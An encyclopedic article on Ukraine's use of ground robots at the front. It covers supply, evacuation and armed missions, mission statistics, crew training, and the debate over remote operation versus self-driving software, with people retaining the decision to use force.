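# Operator control and autonomy in ground robots at the front

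## What ground robots do at the front and which decisions they require

A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle that moves on land. Armies also call it an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), and Ukrainians call it a ground robotic system. An operator some kilometres back steers most of those now at the front with a joystick, while watching video from the vehicle or from a drone above it. Remote-controlled ground vehicles date back at least to the Second World War, when the German army steered a miniature tank, the Goliath, by wire. American bomb-disposal teams later used camera-guided robots in Afghanistan. Ground robots are now used on a new scale. Ukraine, which has fought a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, records more than 30,000 ground robot missions a month, and on some robots software has started to take over parts of the operator's job. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers disagree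 about how much software should take over, which depends a good deal on what the job involves.

Ukraine turned to ground robots because of the kill zone, the belt on both sides of the front where drones watch constantly and most movement risks a strike. Tamar Jacoby, who watched a robot unit at work for Washington Monthly (2026), puts the belt at 20 miles wide. Much of the striking is done by FPV drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Soldiers told the Kyiv Post in November 2025 that a truck in the open cannot survive there, so supplies have to be carried by hand or sent by robot. Carrying half a tonne by hand takes up to ten soldiers with 40 to 50 kilograms each, according to a director of the robot maker RoverTech in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*.

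Supply runs make up most of the work ground robots do at the front. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, sorts the rest into engineering and infantry support. Engineering robots lay and clear mines, pull away barbed wire and deliver demolition charges. Infantry-support robots carry machine guns or grenade launchers, and small "kamikaze" robots drive up to a dugout and explode.

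Robots also evacuate the wounded, though how often is unclear. The head of a casualty treatment point in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade told the Kyiv Post that robots evacuate about 80 percent of the brigade's wounded. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts the robots' share of all medical evacuations at 0.3 percent at most. Neither source explains how its figure was calculated, and the brigade can't be assumed to be typical because it is one of the best-financed in the country.

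A supply robot is usually a low platform on tracks or wheels, roughly the size of a garden cart. The usual load is 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the defence ministry's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), though the Murakha, one of the larger carriers, reportedly takes over half a tonne. The kamikaze robots that Jacoby saw were about 90 centimetres long. Mint reports that the maker of the Varkhan, which Ukraine approved for service in September 2026, claims a top speed of 20 km/h and a range of 37 kilometres with 300 kilograms aboard. Robots at the front move at closer to walking pace, and an Associated Press report in Newsday from September 2025 describes one carrying 200 kilograms at about 6 km/h.

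The same report gives a price range of $1,000 to $64,000. Deliveries through the state marketplace where units order equipment give a better idea of the ordinary price. The marketplace had delivered 1,028 robots worth 487.2 million hryvnias by about the middle of 2026, according to *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026). That averages about 474,000 hryvnias, or around $11,000, per robot. The 3rd Assault Brigade's base model costs about twice that. Units then have to add cameras, radios and often a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service.

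### How many missions, and whose

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, counted 2,931 ground robot missions in November 2025 (Kabachynskyi, 2026, *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*). The ministry's monthly count for 2026, published in LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026), rose from 7,511 in January to 9,072 in March, 16,663 in June and 31,398 in October. The total for those ten months is about 171,000 missions, most of them for supply and evacuation.

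Some English-language coverage credits these missions to the wrong force. The UA.News report attributes the rise from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August to the National Guard, which is only one of Ukraine's services. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) has the same two numbers, and there they cover the Defence Forces, the umbrella term for the army, the National Guard and the other services. The Ukrainian version of the story, UA.News' *Відео* (2026), refers simply to missions by ground robots, so the National Guard evidently slipped in during translation. The counts are for all Ukrainian forces. (The ministry has since revised August to 25,136.)

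The series also needs careful reading because it comes from DELTA, the military's digital battle-management system, which units have an incentive to fill in. A unit earns points for each verified mission, with 70 to 120 points for evacuating one wounded person, and can spend them on drones and other equipment, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*. DELTA logs each successful mission, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), so the totals do not give a failure rate.

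The growth in missions between November and March came mostly from units that were new to using ground robots, or newly reporting their use, and much less from each unit running more missions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) lists 67 units taking part in November and 167 in March. Missions per unit rose only from about 44 to about 54 a month.

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the military to field at least 50,000 ground robots during the year (Asia Times, 2026). By August the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine had contracted more than 22,000, nearly twice the figure for all of 2025, according to its *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), though these may not all have been delivered.

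Russia uses ground robots for the same jobs. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Asia Times that Russia probably has fewer of them at the front. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports the Ukrainian ministry's claim that its drones hit 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026. If that is right, the Russian number is not negligible.

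### The crew and its training

Ground robots take people off the road, but they still need crews. In July 2025, Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* that his unit had so far reduced risk but not the number of personnel.

A crew can be as small as two. In the 20th Lyubart Brigade, one soldier drives a robot that has no camera, guided by video from a drone that another soldier flies. Jacoby counted a commander, three operators and a navigator for three kamikaze robots on one night. Other people load the robot and truck it forward, and the brigade's drone battalion has a workshop of ten to twelve engineers. The 3rd Assault Brigade also has a staff member who watches more than 25 video feeds at once so that her commander can decide whether to send a robot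 or redirect it. The hours are long. The Lowy Institute reports that one Termit, a common tracked model, made 18 sorties in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, which is almost five hours of driving per sortie.

Training that used to take months now sometimes takes days. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes Mykola, a 54-year-old operator in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade with six months in the army, who learned only a day before his first deployment that he would be driving robots. Soldiers from neighbouring units taught him the basics over several days near the front. His battery commander rates the crew's preparation highly and says ground robots are fairly simple to operate.

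Other soldiers are less satisfied. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026), they say the army has no written doctrine for ground robots, too few instructors and around 200 different models in circulation. A manufacturer's representative adds that robot operators lack the simulators that drone pilots practise on. The rest of the job looks harder to learn than steering, which may well be easy.

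### One supply run, decision by decision

Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows a winter delivery by Khartiia, a National Guard formation in the Kharkiv region, from the workshop to the front. The robot, a Tarhan, carries nearly 200 kilograms of food and ammunition. Other units' runs show decisions that are hard to see when a delivery goes smoothly.

A commander first decides whether to send the robot. The request may come from soldiers who have had no food or water for days. David Kirichenko, reporting for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), watched a company of the 92nd Assault Brigade debate evacuating a wounded man, call it off and send a supply robot instead. The company fetched him and another soldier the next night. The wounded also have a say, and some refuse the ride because they think it is too dangerous.

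The next decision is which route to take. Jacoby's crew studied daytime satellite images before a night departure, and in the Lyubart Brigade a soldier first flies a drone along the route to look for obstacles and mines. There may be few options. Kirichenko's company had two viable roads in its sector, and Russian drones patrolled both. Experience matters a lot in this choice. A battalion commander told Euromaidan Press that he had seen crews use the same supply route for half a year, which left their robots exposed to FPV drones.

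The crew also chooses whether to connect to the robot by Starlink, fibre-optic cable, or a mesh network, in which several radios relay the signal. Software already makes some of these choices. The robot in Kirichenko's account had 16 connection points and switched between them automatically to keep the best link.

Khartiia's soldiers bring the Tarhan to a launch point on a trailer behind a pickup, pull off the tarpaulin, lower the trailer as fast as they can and call the operator, who is dozens of kilometres away. He drives the robot off the trailer by remote control, then steers continuously at about 8 km/h, in the dark, over snow and ice. His view is poor. Mykola has only a grainy picture from a front camera. More cameras do not necessarily solve this. Rivero once spent nearly forty minutes inching a four-camera robot down a ravine in Afghanistan, stopping every few metres to piece the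 ground together from different feeds. When Russian jamming knocks out satellite positioning, crews navigate by trees, towers and roads.

At each obstacle, the operator judges whether the robot can cross without getting stuck, tipping over or breaking, then decides whether to push on, go round or back up. Jacoby lists mud, craters, wrecked vehicles, loose fibre-optic cable left by drones, mines, and FPV drones waiting on the ground. Sometimes the crew cannot tell what the obstacle is. The Kyiv Post's reporter saw a robot catch on something that no camera showed, and the operators spun its tracks until it came free.

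When a drone is overhead, the operator has to choose more quickly whether to stop, make for cover or speed up. Often the operator gets no chance to choose, because a front camera does not show the sky. On Jacoby's night the crew had its own drone above the robots but still lost all three. A few kilometres from the target, the lead operator disliked what he saw in a tree line and backed up towards the other two robots. This was reasonable, but it bunched the robots together. A Russian drone then hit two of them at once, and their explosion destroyed the third while the crew was shouting at its operator to push on.

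When the connection that carries the operator's commands and the robot's video fails (loss of link), the operator has to decide whether to wait for the picture to return, try another channel or give up the run. The commander of Kirichenko's company once helped to guide a robot carrying a casualty along 1.7 kilometres of road. The trip took two and a half hours because Starlink dropped out every five metres, and the wounded man lay in the open the whole time.

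If the robot arrives, soldiers come out of their dugout to unload it, and the operator then has to bring it back. The manual gives Mykola's batteries a range of 20 kilometres, but in deep mud and snow they last only for a one-way trip.

The last decision is when to abandon the robot. In Mykola's brigade, soldiers walk several kilometres under threat of FPV drones to free a bogged machine, which brings back some of the risk the robot was meant to remove. The 92nd Brigade sends a second robot with a hook welded on. Jacoby's crew wrote off its three robots. In Small Wars Journal (2025), a company commander in the 92nd reported two robots lost in 60 missions, one of them through operator error, whereas the kamikaze unit reports that a quarter of its robots fail to complete their missions. Both figures come from the units themselves, and the kamikaze robots have a harder route because they drive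 to Russian bunkers.

### What a weapon adds

An armed robot requires all of these decisions and five more: detecting a possible target, identifying it, aiming, firing and ceasing fire. In 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade used a robot with a heavy machine gun to hold a position for 45 days (accounts differ on whether it was summer or autumn). According to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), drones overhead detected movement and relayed targeting data to a remote operator. The 3rd Army Corps calls this Ukraine's first fully robotic defence of a position, in the sense that no infantryman held the post, though people controlled the robot from about four kilometres back.

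Identification means distinguishing a person from the surroundings and also judging whether that person is a civilian, a friendly soldier or hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, and therefore protected from attack). Jacoby recounts how drones and ground robots of the same brigade attacked a Russian dugout in the summer of 2025 until the men inside held up a hand-lettered cardboard sign asking to surrender. The men survived because someone watching a screen understood the sign and the attack stopped. Drone operators watched on camera as the men walked out and lay down, and a Ukrainian soldier approached only after that.

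The steps overlap for a kamikaze robot because driving at the target is most of the attack, and ceasing fire means turning away before the charge goes off.

Software now helps with several steps in this sequence. Sensors on some turrets help find targets and steady the gun. In June 2026 the 3rd Army Corps presented an air-defence turret that, according to Asia Times, can detect, track and engage aerial targets autonomously. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The turret would meet that definition whenever its crew let it fire without approving each target. The deputy commander of the brigade's strike unit told Jacoby that "only a man can pull the trigger", a rule about people that does not describe what the equipment could do.

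### Degrees of control

The supply run above is an example of remote operation, in which a person steers the robot continuously over a communication link. Under supervised autonomy, the machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can take over. An intervention is a period, however short, in which the operator takes over. In 2026, the Khartiia corps's Lava regiment sent a self-driving supply robot along a 20-kilometre route. Software drove 93 percent of the way and the operator's intervention covered 1.4 kilometres, according to the corps's own account in Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту*. Under full autonomy, the machine does the task and no person can step in.

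People who write about weapons often use other terms. A human "in the loop" must act before the machine can. A human "on the loop" watches the machine act and can stop it, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. These terms do not fully correspond to the first set. Someone who presses a button to approve a target that software has found, tracked and aimed at is in the loop, but is hardly operating the gun as Khartiia's driver operates the Tarhan. This is why there are demands for meaningful human control, which requires people to keep enough understanding, time and power over an attack to make it their own decision.

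Both vocabularies apply to tasks, and a robot performs many of them. The table shows an armed robot with equipment that units or makers had reported by late 2026, though not all on one machine.

| Task | Who or what does it | Degree of control | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to go, choosing the route | Commander and navigator | Human decision | In the loop |
| Switching between communication links | Software | Full autonomy | Out of the loop |
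| Following a road mapped beforehand | Software, with the operator watching | Supervised autonomy | On the loop |
| Passing an obstacle that the software cannot handle | Operator | Remote operation | In the loop |
| Keeping the gun steady | Stabiliser | Full autonomy | Out of the loop |
| Identifying a target and firing | Operator | Remote operation | In the loop |

Calling a ground robot "autonomous" or "remote-controlled" as a whole would be wrong for half the decisions its work requires. Few people mind if software picks the radio channel, but almost everyone cares who fires. The degree of autonomy can also change during a task without anyone choosing it. If the link fails while software is driving, the operator is no longer on the loop, and the robot either stops or continues unsupervised.

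## The case for keeping an operator at the controls

Mykola Zinkevych commands NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's unit of armed and explosive robots, and he calls his unit "partly autonomy haters". In dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky*, an interview from late 2025, he accepts software that helps to aim a weapon or watch a sector, but objects to software that lets a strike robot make its own decisions or drive itself. He says the robot replaces the hands that hold a soldier's weapon, so that the soldier can be somewhere else. On this view, the robot has done its job once the soldier is out of the kill zone, and self-driving is unnecessary.

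Robots do make soldiers safer, though units tend to overstate by how much. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a strike that destroys a robot leaves its operator alive. Zinkevych estimates that about 40 infantrymen, each carrying 20 kilograms, would have to walk to deliver the 800 kilograms a battalion needs in a night. NC13 also advertises 6,000 lives saved. Zinkevych told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that this is the number of people whom robots replaced on strike missions. Those people would not necessarily all have died. For instance, the unit sends two explosive robots to destroy a dugout, a task that would otherwise take up to eight soldiers. Even as a count of people replaced, the figure looks high. In nine months the unit recorded just over 60 assaults and special operations, 103 sabotage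 missions and just over 400 strikes. If none of these overlapped and each spared eight soldiers, the total would be about 4,500.

Zinkevych's second reason is that strike missions vary. He told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that supply robots follow established routes to known positions, whereas his crews might attack a dugout one day, lay an ambush behind Russian lines the next and support an assault the day after. Plans can also change mid-mission. On one mission in 2025, the unit set out to destroy Russian shelters and ended up taking prisoners. Small Wars Journal adds that driving a ground robot takes a deeper understanding of terrain than flying a drone. RAND compares the task with that of self-driving taxis, which still have difficulty on city streets even with road markings and traffic laws.

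RAND's commentary appeared in April 2026, before the Lava regiment reported that software had driven 93 percent of a supply route, so it now understates what software can do on a road that is already mapped. The run is weak evidence of how software would perform on Zinkevych's missions, which rarely follow such a road.

Cost is another reason to rely on the operator. Self-driving needs a lot of computing power, according to RAND. An onboard computer makes the robot more expensive and complicated, while a remote computer needs the same vulnerable link as a remote driver. Price matters because robots do not last long. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a Khartiia commander says robots near Kupiansk now survive three or four missions, compared with 12 to 15 before. At the state marketplace's average price of about $11,000, that raises the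 cost of the machine from roughly $800 to roughly $3,000 per mission.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A computer that adds a tenth to the robot's price pays for itself if the robot then survives a tenth more missions. RAND gives no price for the computer. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which draws on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a navigation module for FPV drones that costs only $50 to $100. That module only has to guide the drone through the last stretch of its flight. A system that can drive a robot for kilometres over broken ground will cost more, and the argument depends on how much more.

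The last argument is that keeping an operator makes it clear who is responsible for a strike. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground robot department at Brave1, told UNITED24 Media that for now the robot and its operator "are working together", and the operator makes the key decisions. Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026), which summarises a longer interview with him, describes the goal as "Level 4" automation, in which software handles most processes but a person always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate. That gives software a far larger role than Zinkevych wants, but both men leave the decision to strike with a person. After a bad strike, a commander or a court therefore knows whose decision to examine, and does not have to work out whether the fault lay with the programmer, the manufacturer or the officer who switched the machine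 on.

Even people who operate robots remotely want autonomy for some tasks. Captain Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves told Janes in February 2026 that he wanted a mobile anti-FPV weapon that "has autonomy". This is fairly consistent with the argument about responsibility, because an FPV drone has nobody aboard.

### The 45-day position

In the best-known achievement of remote operation, a machine-gun robot reportedly held a position for 45 days in 2025. The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a Browning heavy machine gun, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report, attribute the claim to the 3rd Army Corps, which said the robot needed only light maintenance and a fresh charge every two days. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, also reports that it was reloaded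 every 48 hours. At that rate, it was serviced about 22 times, and each time either soldiers had to reach the robot or the operator had to drive it back to them.

The claim that the robot "held" the position also needs qualification. In The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia* (2026), Zinkevych says the robot moved up to watch for Russian soldiers and lay down suppressive fire, then withdrew to cover in the evenings. This is hard to reconcile with his statement, which Kirichenko quotes, that "only the UGV system was present at the position". Something else must have watched the position at night, perhaps the drones that were already finding targets for the gun.

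The operators worked in shifts. DevDroid's head of research, Oleg Fedoryshyn, told The Independent that controlling an area for 24 hours is easier from a safe place 50 kilometres away, where a colleague can take over. He was describing what the system allows, but the crew in this case reportedly sat about four kilometres back, well inside the kill zone but much safer than in a trench at the front.

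No one outside the Ukrainian military and its suppliers has confirmed the 45-day figure, and the details vary. Shmyryov's interview with the Transatlantic Dialogue Center describes a robot holding a position for "nearly two months". In the dev.ua interview, Zinkevych refers to robots and positions in the plural, although that may be a translation error. Small Wars Journal puts the robot's price at $10,000 to $30,000, while DevDroid charges the Ukrainian military about $50,000 for one with a Browning. More importantly, none of these accounts gives the number or size of the Russian attacks, and 45 days in a quiet sector would mostly test the robot's batteries and maintenance.

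Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. Zinkevych partly agrees. He thinks technology can take over up to 80 percent of an infantryman's tasks, but says ground counts as Ukrainian only where Ukrainian infantrymen are on it. Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček (2026), in *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations*, reached a similar view after reviewing the literature and consulting ten military practitioners. They found robots best suited to supply, evacuation, reconnaissance and engineering, and considered direct combat promising but limited by communications, mobility and operator workload.

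### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive that the 3rd Army Corps fought north of Lyman in 2026, used remote operation on a much larger scale. The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi*, a Reuters report based on interviews with six participants, describes remotely controlled robots attacking Russian positions with heavy machine guns, grenade launchers and explosives. Other robots cleared minefields, and small groups of soldiers then advanced under drone cover. According to RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026), heavy bomber drones also dropped explosive robots ten kilometres behind Russian lines, so the robots avoided the most dangerous part of the drive. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, writes that the robots supported the infantry and did not replace it, and he lists other roles, including reconnaissance, electronic warfare, deception,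 mine laying, guarding the flanks and evacuating the wounded.

RealClearDefense puts the total at about 15,700 completed missions and 3,300 tons of cargo. That averages 210 kilograms per mission, close to an ordinary load for a supply robot, so most of the missions must have been deliveries rather than the machine-gun missions seen in videos. The total also leaves out failed missions. One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five.

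Open-source analysts who map the front recorded that Ukraine had regained 277 square kilometres by the end of the operation in October. Other information about the operation comes from the Ukrainian side. Reuters could not verify the accounts of the fighting or Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi's claim that Russia lost about seven times as many troops as Ukraine.

No one can yet say how much of the success was due to the robots. The corps also struck Russian supply routes far behind the front, hunted drone pilots, jammed Russian drones and staged a diversionary assault. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Reuters that the area had fewer drones than some other parts of the front. One of Ukraine's best forces carried out the operation, using a military satellite service for some of its communications. Under those conditions, remotely operated robots could support an infantry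 attack over several months. It is unknown whether self-driving robots would have done better or worse, because Vivaldi offered no comparison.

### The cost in people

Yabchanka, who uses remote operation, raised an objection to it when he told the Kyiv Independent that his unit had reduced risk but not personnel. RAND agrees that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Zinkevych told Liuksikov much the same, explaining that people still have to control, maintain and upgrade the machines.

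Some operators take a long time to train. Zinkevych says it is hard to train a machine gunner and harder still to teach one to use a remote turret with quirky software. NC13's course lasts a month and a half. Viktor Pavlov, a founder of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot school, told Censor.NET that the school has an eight-month waiting list. The state welcomes the school but does not yet fund it, so the founders have to find the money themselves.

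The usual reply is that an army short of soldiers gains a great deal by keeping the ones it has. Zinkevych told dev.ua that every trip adds to an operator's experience, and that an operator who survives can pass that experience on. He would like to move operators out of range, into civilian cities.

Remote operation also makes use of people whom the infantry would struggle to recruit or keep. Half of NC13's soldiers had left other units without permission. Zinkevych describes one who left because of a bad commander and is now content to fight, partly because nobody will send him straight into an assault. Another 40 percent are young people, about half of them between 18 and 20. A man who would desert from a trench but will drive a robot adds to the force, and a simple headcount does not reflect that gain.

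The objection is also a weaker argument for self-driving than it first appears. If every mission took about five hours at the controls, as in the Termit's log, October's 31,398 missions would have needed about 155,000 hours of driving, or roughly 770 people driving 200 hours a month. This is only a rough estimate from one robot's record, but it suggests that drivers are a small part of the workforce. Even if software did all the driving, people would still have to load and repair the robots, plan the missions and often fly the drone overhead. Software would save more labour on armed robots that need someone watching around the clock, but those are the robots their commander least wants it to control.

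### Distance and the threshold for force

Keeping a person at the controls does not ensure lawful or restrained attacks. Elke Schwarz, who studies military technology at Queen Mary University of London, told The Independent that when people operate a weapon from a distance, "there is a risk that the threshold to use force becomes lowered", with civilians bearing the consequences. Danger to one's own soldiers is a reason to hold back, and a remotely operated robot removes that danger. Her argument is uncomfortable for defenders of remote operation because they value this protection for soldiers most.

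The threshold could mean a government's willingness to go to war, a commander's to order an attack or an operator's to fire. The first hardly applies to Ukraine, which is defending itself against an invasion, and Schwarz acknowledges that Kyiv is developing these tactics "out of necessity". Commanders do seem more willing to order attacks. Zinkevych wants battalion commanders to plan attacks with robots first and then decide what the infantry should do. His unit's 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines probably include many that no commander would have ordered on foot. However, more attacks on Russian soldiers are not in themselves unlawful, and NC13's figures do not cover civilians.

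At the third threshold, distance may instead make restraint easier. A soldier in a trench who hesitates over a figure in the dark may be killed, whereas an operator who waits risks only a robot. Whether operators do wait depends on their orders, their training and how badly the unit needs the robot back. Schwarz's objection would also apply at least as strongly to robots that choose their own targets, so it supports restricting remote attacks more than it supports handing them to software.

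Gaza could provide a test of Schwarz's argument in a crowded city. Israeli forces have reportedly driven remote-controlled vehicles full of explosives into built-up areas and detonated them. If Schwarz is right, commanders should have used these vehicles in places they would otherwise not have attacked. There is too little public evidence to tell whether they did. Böhm and colleagues compared Syria, Gaza and Ukraine, found Gaza the least documented, and concluded that open sources cannot reliably establish the scale, frequency or effect of ground robot use there. Testing the argument would require records of individual attacks, including who chose the target, who was nearby, what warning they received and what the army would have done without the vehicle. If the alternative was an air strike on the same building, the vehicle changed the method of attack but did not lower the threshold for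 attacking.

The legal half of the objection does not depend on those records, because an operator can steer an explosive vehicle to the right spot and still have no control over who is within reach of the blast. NC13 once used a robot to deliver three aerial bombs to a Russian supply route. On an empty road, that endangers no civilians, but the same charge in an inhabited street could kill dozens, however well the operator drove. The legal difference depends on what the commander knew about the people nearby and whether he took them into account.

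Defenders of remote operation can make a limited claim about responsibility. A person at the controls gives investigators someone to question about an unlawful attack, and has a chance to refuse to carry it out. These safeguards don't help civilians much if the orders are bad and nobody investigates.

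## The case for letting the machine drive while people decide on force

Several people who build and command Ukrainian ground robots would let software drive and leave the decision to use force to people, because the person accountable for a strike does not need to have steered the robot into position. Andrii Kopach, who commands the Lava regiment's ground robot battalion, said after its self-driving supply run that the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". In Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, he describes a dispatcher as someone who monitors the robot's movement and takes over only where necessary.

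Kopach's position is closer to Zinkevych's than it seems. Zinkevych distrusts self-driving on strike missions, where the ground and the plan change every time. Kopach was talking about a supply robot on a road his regiment had already mapped. They differ over whether driving is a routine task or part of the fighting, and the answer may well depend on what the robot carries.

### Reasons to hand over the steering

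Driving a ground robot takes many hours of concentration, and any mistake can wreck the mission, the Khartiia corps told Interfax-Ukraine. Missions can last up to a day and a half, according to an operator in the Achilles brigade, a Ukrainian drone and robot unit, cited by LB.ua. Nobody can steer well for that long, so a crew has to change drivers, and each new driver has to work out where the robot is and what is around it.

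Steering also takes attention away from threats. Soldiers from the Lava regiment say that an operator who isn't driving can watch for mines and FPV ambushes, UA.News reports. Viktor Pavlov, who founded the 3rd Army Corps's ground robot school, wants software to help spot threats too. In Focus's *Оператор не помічає*, he describes a program that draws a green square around a suspicious object in the video. Without it, an operator may mistake a drone parked on the ground for a stone and drive on, and the drone then takes off and attacks. With a warning, the operator could reverse or go round.

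Pavlov's assistant does the looking while a person steers, which is almost the opposite of Lava's arrangement. If operators mistake parked drones for stones, more time to look will be of limited help. Crews would probably want both kinds of software.

A remote driver also needs live video. The Achilles operator said that when it fails, he cannot always control the robot properly, so it may stop somewhere dangerous and the crew may lose it. Software on board can keep steering when the video drops out. The wounded man's robot, which kept losing Starlink, took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 kilometres. At an ordinary 6 km/h, the trip would have taken about 17 minutes.

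The argument about personnel is weaker for now. Kopach eventually wants one dispatcher for several robots, and he expects the same people to make significantly more trips. His regiment's mission did not test this because it involved only one self-driving robot. Drivers are also a small part of the workforce, so the number of trips may depend more on how fast other people can load and repair the robots.

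### Ukraine's official line on who fires

Ukraine's stated position comes mainly from Danylo Tsvok, who heads an artificial intelligence centre that the defence ministry set up in March 2026. In the ministry's *Defense AI Center A1*, he stresses that Ukraine is not pursuing fully autonomous combat systems, because people must keep control over final decisions. The ministry was relaying his interview with the Associated Press, published as Gatopoulos and Arhirova's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. The statement is official because the ministry published it, but it is not a law or an order to units, and it does not define "final decisions".

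A Ukrainian official quoted in Small Wars Journal explains the policy by saying that Ukrainian forces still operate among civilians, including children and elderly people, and that letting ground robots decide to strike there would be very dangerous. This is a reason to keep people in charge of firing, but it does not apply to a robot steering itself around a crater, and the ministry's statement does not restrict self-driving either.

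Tsvok was less absolute in June. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), he calls a human in the loop the most effective approach and the one Ukraine is currently pursuing. But he says a turret that recognises objects automatically could operate by itself if the enemy is clearly coming from one direction and no friendly forces are in the area. Where civilians may be present, he says, the problem is how to manage the risk. He told Reuters the same month, in an interview relayed by Glavnoe, that autonomous systems might one day recommend actions faster than people can decide on them. By October, President Zelensky was warning of a real chance that artificial intelligence would be making battlefield decisions within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?*.

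In practice, Ukraine seems mostly to leave decisions on force to people. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that CSIS had found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and engages targets by itself. An association of Ukrainian arms makers told RBC-Ukraine that most combat systems leave the decision to open fire to a commander or operator. The hardest case is a turret that more than ten units are deploying against drones guided by fibre-optic cable. Army Technology calls it autonomous and says it detects and tracks the drones and calculates how to hit them, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* describes Ukrainian turrets as firing under an operator's remote control. The two reports may be describing different turrets, or different settings on the same one. Because the drones have nobody aboard, the turret is a poor test of what Ukraine would allow against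 people.

Official assurances of this kind are weak evidence alone, because Russia has given one too. In August 2023 a Russian defence ministry official told a television channel that the decision to use weapons would always stay with a person, according to TASS. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian developer describes a Russian Molniya drone that hit someone at a petrol station, and says specialists believe it chose its target itself. If they are right, the Russian assurance meant little. The Ukrainian one is more credible because officials give a practical reason for it, concern for their own civilians, but outsiders would need to see the equipment and the orders to confirm it.

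### How the Lava regiment's robot drove itself

The Lava regiment announced its mission on 28 October 2026. The robot carried supplies in the Kharkiv sector, using software that the company Apex AI is still developing. The regiment helped set the technical requirements and ran field tests.

The system needs two robots. The first drives the route and scans the ground with lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses. The scan becomes a three-dimensional model of the terrain, which the second robot uses to navigate while carrying the load. Its cameras detect the road, the verge and any obstacles in real time, presumably catching any changes since the scan, and the software decides how to proceed. The operator can adjust the track, set the speed for particular sections or take over.

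Software drove 93 percent of the route, or 18.6 of its 20 kilometres, and a person drove the other 1.4. The regiment's own figures contradict some later reports that left the person out. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* says the robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention", and UA.News says it did so without operator intervention.

A percentage of distance may also overstate the software's ability, since the 1.4 kilometres could have been the hardest part of the route. The regiment's announcement does not explain why the operator took over, or whether he had planned to. Whether he had planned to matters a lot for the idea of a dispatcher. At the 8 km/h at which Khartiia's crew drives its Tarhan, the intervention would have lasted about ten minutes in a trip of two and a half hours. An operator who knows when those ten minutes will come can do something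 else until then, perhaps with another robot, but otherwise he has to watch the whole trip.

A robot also has to cross the kill zone to make the scan, and the regiment does not specify who steered it. If a person did, the first delivery saved no driving, because someone drove 20 kilometres for the scan and another 1.4 for the delivery. Reusing the model would reduce the driving needed for later deliveries. Three deliveries would need about 24 kilometres of human driving in total, compared with 60 by remote operation, if the operator took over for the same distance each time and the model stayed accurate.

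However, reusing a route makes the robots easier for FPV drones to find, and a unit that has mapped a road has one more reason to keep using it. Mapping several roads would reduce the problem but require more scanning trips.

### How AI KIT works

Tencore, which makes the Termit, takes a different approach with its AI KIT, a self-contained module that fits on the robot and draws power from it. The company first showed the module publicly in July 2026 and does not mention any need for a scanning trip.

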